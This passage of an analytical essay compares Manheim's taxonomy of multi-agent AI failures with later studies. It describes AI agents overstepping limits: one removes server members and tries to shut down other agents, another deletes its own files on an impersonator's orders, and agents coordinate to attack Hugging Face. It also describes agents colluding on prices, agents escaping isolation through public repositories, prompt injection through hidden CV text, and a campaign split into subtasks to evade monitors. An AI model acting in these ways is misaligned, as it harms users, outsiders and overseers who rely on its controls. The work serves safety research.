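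Model 5.2 is not closely related to Goodhart's law, because V could have a perfect metric and still fail. Manheim seems to include such attacks largely for practical reasons, since breaking into an insecure computer may take much less effort than fooling the AI system it runs.

### An agent with someone else's rulebook

Manheim later co-wrote *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which outsiders gained control of AI agents without breaking into anything. The team ran the agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Some used Claude Opus, and others used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had a human owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. It could run commands on its machine and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating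 instructions. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The eleven case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often.

In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members and their alleged offences. When the researcher reminded Ash to check which holiday it was, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server.

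Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent too. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the second agent acted on the rules.

Cruder attempts failed in another case, where an agent refused to spread malicious instructions that a researcher had disguised as a system update or placed in an image. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a request that relied on fake signs of authority. The constitution probably worked because it looked like a harmless joint project and Ash had helped write it.

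### Spoofing or co-option?

The constitution case fits Manheim's definition of goal co-option, since Ash relied on a document that an opponent controlled. But the researcher got it into Ash's memory through ordinary conversation, which looks more like spoofing.

In conventional software, attacks on an agent's data are easier to separate from attacks on its machinery. False quotes can make a pricing program set a bad price, but they can't rewrite its pricing rule unless the program has a security flaw. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve it, and the model may treat this text as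 an instruction. Developers can train models to prioritise their real instructions, but David C argues that the weakness may never go away entirely, because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Shapira and colleagues also consider this weakness a structural feature of these systems.

One way to distinguish spoofing from co-option is to ask whether V would choose well again if it learned the true facts. A trader misled by Coscia's orders would, because the trader's aims and methods are intact, so this is spoofing. The ban list also counts as spoofing, since it made claims about people, and Ash would have had little reason to remove them if it had known the claims were false. The holidays count as co-option because they were rules, so there was no false belief to correct. The same document therefore contained both spoofing and co-option, and Ash read it in the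 same way each time.

Spoofing can also lead to co-option. In another case study, a researcher gained control of Ash's machinery by adopting the display name of its owner. Ash noticed the deception in the channel where the two had already been talking, but not in a new private channel. There it followed the researcher's orders to delete its memory and configuration files, and it accepted a change of administrator. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a similar warning from a researcher behind the DeepMind study that attackers can chain different kinds of attack on AI agents or spread them across several agents.

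Manheim presented breaking into a victim system as easier than fooling it. But an opponent can break into an agent built on a language model by fooling it, and may need only the ability to write something the agent will read.

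## Is the list complete, is it new, and what can be done about the failures?

If a single document can both deceive an agent and take it over, the five modes overlap. Missing categories would be a more serious fault. Manheim concedes that the paper's examples are incomplete, because they mostly involve either one attacker and one victim or several individually harmless agents. They leave out agents that manipulate a victim through a third party and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system.

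Manheim also deliberately excludes two kinds of failure. The first is basic bad design, such as a system that picks up prejudice from biased data. The second is the feedback loop, as in predictive policing, where a model predicts more crime in areas with a large minority population, the police patrol those areas more heavily and so find more crime, and the model then trains on the new figures. Overoptimisation and other agents may play only an indirect part in this, though Manheim expects the loops to be especially hard to recognise when several systems interact. Both exclusions are reasonable in a paper about metrics, but the omission of coordinated groups is harder to defend because the paper is also about how multiple agents interact.

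### Sorting by what the agents want

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call Manheim's paper the work most similar to their own. They find overoptimisation a helpful way to understand the risks from groups of agents, but think it cannot neatly capture every factor behind them.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure between agents with identical goals. In conflict, the agents' goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. Hammond and colleagues treat deception and security weaknesses as risk factors that can lead to failures, and they list seven such factors.

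They illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American rules for emergency vehicles, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

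Hammond and colleagues do not match their categories to Manheim's one by one, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Manheim's mode | Nearest equivalent in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Miscoordination or conflict, depending on the agents' goals; destabilising dynamics as a risk factor |
| Coordination failure | Miscoordination if the goals are identical (Model 2.2), conflict if they only overlap |
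| Adversarial misalignment | Conflict if both agents could gain from cooperating; no failure mode if their goals are opposed (Model 3.1) |
| Input spoofing and filtering | Information asymmetries, a risk factor |
| Goal co-option | Multi-agent security, a risk factor |
| No equivalent | Collusion |

Neither list contains the other. Model 3.1 falls outside Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes because one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and they leave out failures to cooperate in such settings. They also mention the Amazon pricing spiral in their discussion of collusion, but accidental steering describes it better. The two sellers' programs were not cooperating, and the absurd price probably earned neither seller anything.

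### When every agent gets what it wants

Collusion is the largest gap in Manheim's list. He defines a failing agent as one that damages its own interest, but successful colluders benefit. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and 90 customers each buy one unit, splitting evenly among the sellers with the lowest price. If competition brings the price down to 11, each seller earns 30. If the sellers agree never to go below 15, each earns 150. The customers together pay 360 more, but no seller has failed by Manheim's definition.

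Anthropic ran a similar pricing game with groups of three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

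The agreements in the private channel are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because fierce competition would also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price, though one close to cost. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but does not say how high the prices were. Hammond and colleagues cite better evidence on price levels from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally.

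Groups of agents can also harm outsiders in ways unrelated to prices. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a talk in which OpenAI researchers revealed that their agents had coordinated through unintended channels to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

Manheim mentions collusion only in a remark after the list. He says that agents can pay others to behave in certain ways, which can create or magnify any of the five failures, and that these failures can stop collusion from benefiting the colluders. That may be true of cartels that break up, but cartels that last harm other people, which the definition doesn't cover.

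One could make the definition fit by treating the customers as victims. A shopping agent that assumes sellers compete has an incomplete model of them, and the sellers profit from its mistake. This would be adversarial misalignment by several opponents acting together, a kind of case Manheim's examples leave out.

### The reviewer's questions

In the reviewers' comments, which the journal published with the paper, one anonymous reviewer had trouble telling some of the models apart. The reviewer asked how hiding true evidence differs from planting false evidence, since both alter the data a victim learns from. Manheim answered that an opponent may have the ability or resources to do only one of the two.

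The reviewer also thought part of Model 5.3, in which an opponent alters a victim's stored data, looked the same as planting false data in Model 4.1. Manheim replied that in Model 5.3 the opponent changes the data at the point where the system trains on them, which may take less effort than planting false data in the outside world.

Both answers are about the opponent's access and costs, and the victim may learn the same wrong lesson in each case. The distinctions are still useful for defence, since a company that screens the data it collects won't catch changes someone makes afterwards. They are less useful as evidence that the list contains five different ways for a metric to fail.

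The reviewer still doubted whether a financial example of spoofing belonged under adversarial misalignment. Manheim called the difference "admittedly small" and explained it with a hypothetical. A share trades at $5, and a program posts an order to buy a million shares at $10, then immediately cancels it. Another program buys shares to fill the order, perhaps from the spoofer at an inflated price, and loses money because the order no longer exists.

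The second program would not have lost money if the order had been genuine, whereas a program lured in by another trader's real purchases loses money even though the evidence is true. This suggests that we can separate the two modes by asking whether the victim would have done well if the evidence had been true.

### Old problems under new names?

An early objection to the preprint was that researchers in other fields already knew about most of these problems. Accidental steering seemed new, but coordination failure looked like a large prisoner's dilemma. Adversarial misalignment looked like a special case of the principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with interests of its own. Spoofing, filtering and goal co-option looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment. And overfishing would happen even if every fleet knew what it would lead to.

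Manheim agreed that there was a tremendous amount of related work, in fields from public policy to evolutionary theory, but was unsure how much a survey of it would help people working on AI coordination. He also argued that game theory's results depend on overly strong assumptions, such as that agents are rational and know one another's goals. A theorist can instead assume that agents are uncertain about one another's goals, but must then specify the form of that uncertainty, and an agent's real goal may not be among the possibilities included.

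The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma holds for part of the category. The two selfish bidders used to illustrate Model 2.1 face exactly this dilemma if they can bid only 1 or 5. Each ends up with 19 if both bid 1, and with 15 if both bid 5. If one bids 5 and the other 1, the high bidder gets about 21.7 and the low bidder 12.3. The comparison doesn't hold for Model 2.2, because agents that know they share a goal gain nothing by outbidding each other.

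The other comparisons are looser. In Model 3.1, the victim has not hired the opponent or delegated anything to it. Goal co-option is not always a form of adversarial misalignment either, because an intruder can overwrite a victim's output without modeling how the victim decides.

The point about overfishing is correct. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse only 54 per cent of the time. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more, so seeing what the others did could make matters worse. A collapse therefore doesn't require ignorance, though ignorance can be enough to cause one, as in Model 1.2, where agents that want the same outcome ruin it because they don't know the limit.

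Manheim's complaint about game theory is strongest against the textbook form. Two rational sellers who knew each other's pricing rules would not have let a book about flies reach $23 million, so a theory that assumes such sellers cannot explain the episode. But game theorists have long studied players with private information and limited rationality, and Hammond and colleagues draw on that work. Manheim grants that the failures could be expressed in game-theoretic notation, though this would require more complicated models. He offers a simpler description that draws attention to the agents' mistaken models of one another. He never made the survey, so he did not establish which of the problems older fields had already solved.

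### Five general remedies

Manheim reviews the main approaches to AI safety and finds that some help little when other agents cause the problem. One approach is to optimise less. A quantilizer, which Manheim credits to Taylor, ranks the available actions by the metric and picks one at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. Suppose the highest-scoring of 1,000 actions does terrible harm. An ordinary optimiser chooses it every time, while a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth chooses it 1 time in 100.

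Manheim writes that such methods can prevent accidental overoptimisation and keep an agent from exploiting others, but don't protect against exploitative agents or systemic failures that arise from interaction. In Model 1.2, they may achieve little even among harmless agents. Five agents that each contribute 3 always overshoot a threshold of 12. If each instead picks at random from the top half of the range between 0 and 3, they overshoot in 22.5 per cent of cases. With a sixth agent, the figure rises to about 92 per cent. A safe setting therefore depends on how many other agents there are, which an agent may not know. If an opponent has already removed the good options, a quantilizer just picks at random among the bad ones.

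Complete isolation would prevent all five failures by stopping AI systems from interacting, but Manheim is unsure that developers can make isolation escape-proof. Partial isolation has already failed. Anderson reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A system may also have learned from poisoned data before it was isolated. And a completely isolated agent couldn't trade or book appointments.

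A third approach is a formal guarantee of safe behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed one for self-driving cars, which was possible because the physics of avoiding a collision is well understood. Such guarantees could help with accidental steering, but only if designers know where the danger lies. They also cover only the harms they specify. As Manheim told the reviewer, someone could manipulate a car that meets the safety guarantee so that it could not reach its destination.

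Manheim considers human oversight already infeasible for many systems, and unlikely to prevent exploitation any better than people do. How much it helps depends largely on how fast the system acts. Someone apparently noticed the price of the Amazon book within a day of its peak, but a trading program can place and cancel an order within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review it.

Better-specified goals would narrow the gap between each agent's metric and its goal. They would remove the quirk that the opponent exploits in Model 3.2, for example, but they would not stop an intruder from replacing a victim's output. They would also not prevent every conflict between agents, because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, agents that faithfully serve different people can still clash if those people want different things.

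Teams of agents can neglect an ethical aim when they divide up work, even if the aim applies to the whole team. In a separate study, Anthropic compared teams of agents with single agents. On software tasks, the teams split the work into parts that individual agents solved alone, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. A single agent was more likely to consider the entire problem. However, the teams also found some solutions that scored high on ethics and moderately well on business.

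### Unavoidable, or avoidable if anticipated?

Manheim writes that the dynamics behind these failures seem unavoidable as long as certain basic problems about how agents model their world remain unsolved, but also that the failures are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". These statements are compatible if the first is about failures in general and the second is about particular cases. Fleets that learn where a fish stock collapses can agree on a quota, but they still won't know the next threshold. Anticipating the failures is also hard, because Manheim expects them to be surprising.

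Manheim's warning about delay is harder to accept. He argues that the problems will become intractable if designers put them off, and that once unsafe systems are in wide use, safer methods could hardly stop exploitation unless those systems were recalled. Yet he also suggests redesigning financial markets, where such systems were already trading when he wrote. The American ban on spoofing took effect when fast trading programs were already common, and regulators have enforced it without recalling them all. The ban has not ended spoofing, but Manheim hopes only to mitigate the failures, even if designers act early.

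### Proposals from 2026

Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents could agree on good practice and shared protocols, might prevent failures like the flooded job queue. The forum would directly address coordination failure, and it could also help with accidental steering because agents could report how much each was adding to the total. Anthropic cautions that success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives, and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

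A forum would also give sellers a place to fix prices. People could read a public forum, unlike the private channel in the pricing game, but agents that can match prices through a listings board may not need to discuss them.

To deal with agents that misbehave, Anderson argues that the model monitoring an agent should always be a different one, ideally from a different family, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, 1 per cent will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent will when their mistakes are always the same.

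Even a good monitor can fail if it follows one agent at a time. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which separate Claude agents carried out. Accidental steering is similarly hard to detect because each agent's contribution may be unobjectionable. Anderson also warns that adding another AI grader during training will not stop bad behaviour that still earns a high reward, because training will push the models to hide it better.

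Neither proposal deals with collusion between sellers, for which governments already have tools. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing collusion between language models in markets, summarises work by Idowu and colleagues that adapts these tools to AI agents, including sanctions, audits, changes to market design and leniency for those who report a cartel. The open problems include how to tell which agent is responsible, how to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and what to do about agents whose identities are not fixed. The last problem could weaken leniency in particular. A company confesses because it expects to still exist when fines are imposed, but an operator can delete an agent and start an identical one under another name, so the penalty would have to fall on the operator.
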